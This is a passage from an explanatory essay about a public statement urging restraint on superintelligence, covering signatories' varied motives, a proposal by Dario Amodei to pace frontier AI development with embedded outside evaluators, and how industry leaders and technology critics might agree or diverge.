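The signatories had different reasons. The statement's preamble mentions economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom and dignity as well as extinction. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, described the statement as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt wanted AI tools that could help cure diseases, but he objected to AI that imitates people, preys on children and keeps everyone hooked to sell advertisements, which is a complaint about companies as much as machines. The preamble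 also says that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity, so people could sign without objecting to technology in general.

Calls for restraint continued in July 2026 with "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that AI was starting to help build better AI across the industry. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

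None of these men wants less technology in the long run. In a 2024 essay, "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei hoped AI would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years. He wants to slow down so that this future arrives safely. All three also run or own companies that compete to build AI. A shared slowdown would hurt each of them much less than slowing down alone, which matters even if their motives are sincere.

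Paul Kingsnorth could support the same pause, hoping it would never end. While nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, he and Amodei can agree about what to do next year. They would start to disagree if scientists agreed that it was safe, which is the first of the October statement's two conditions for building it. Many AI safety researchers would then have no further objection, but critics of technology would have to persuade the public, whose support is the second condition, to keep refusing something that worked.
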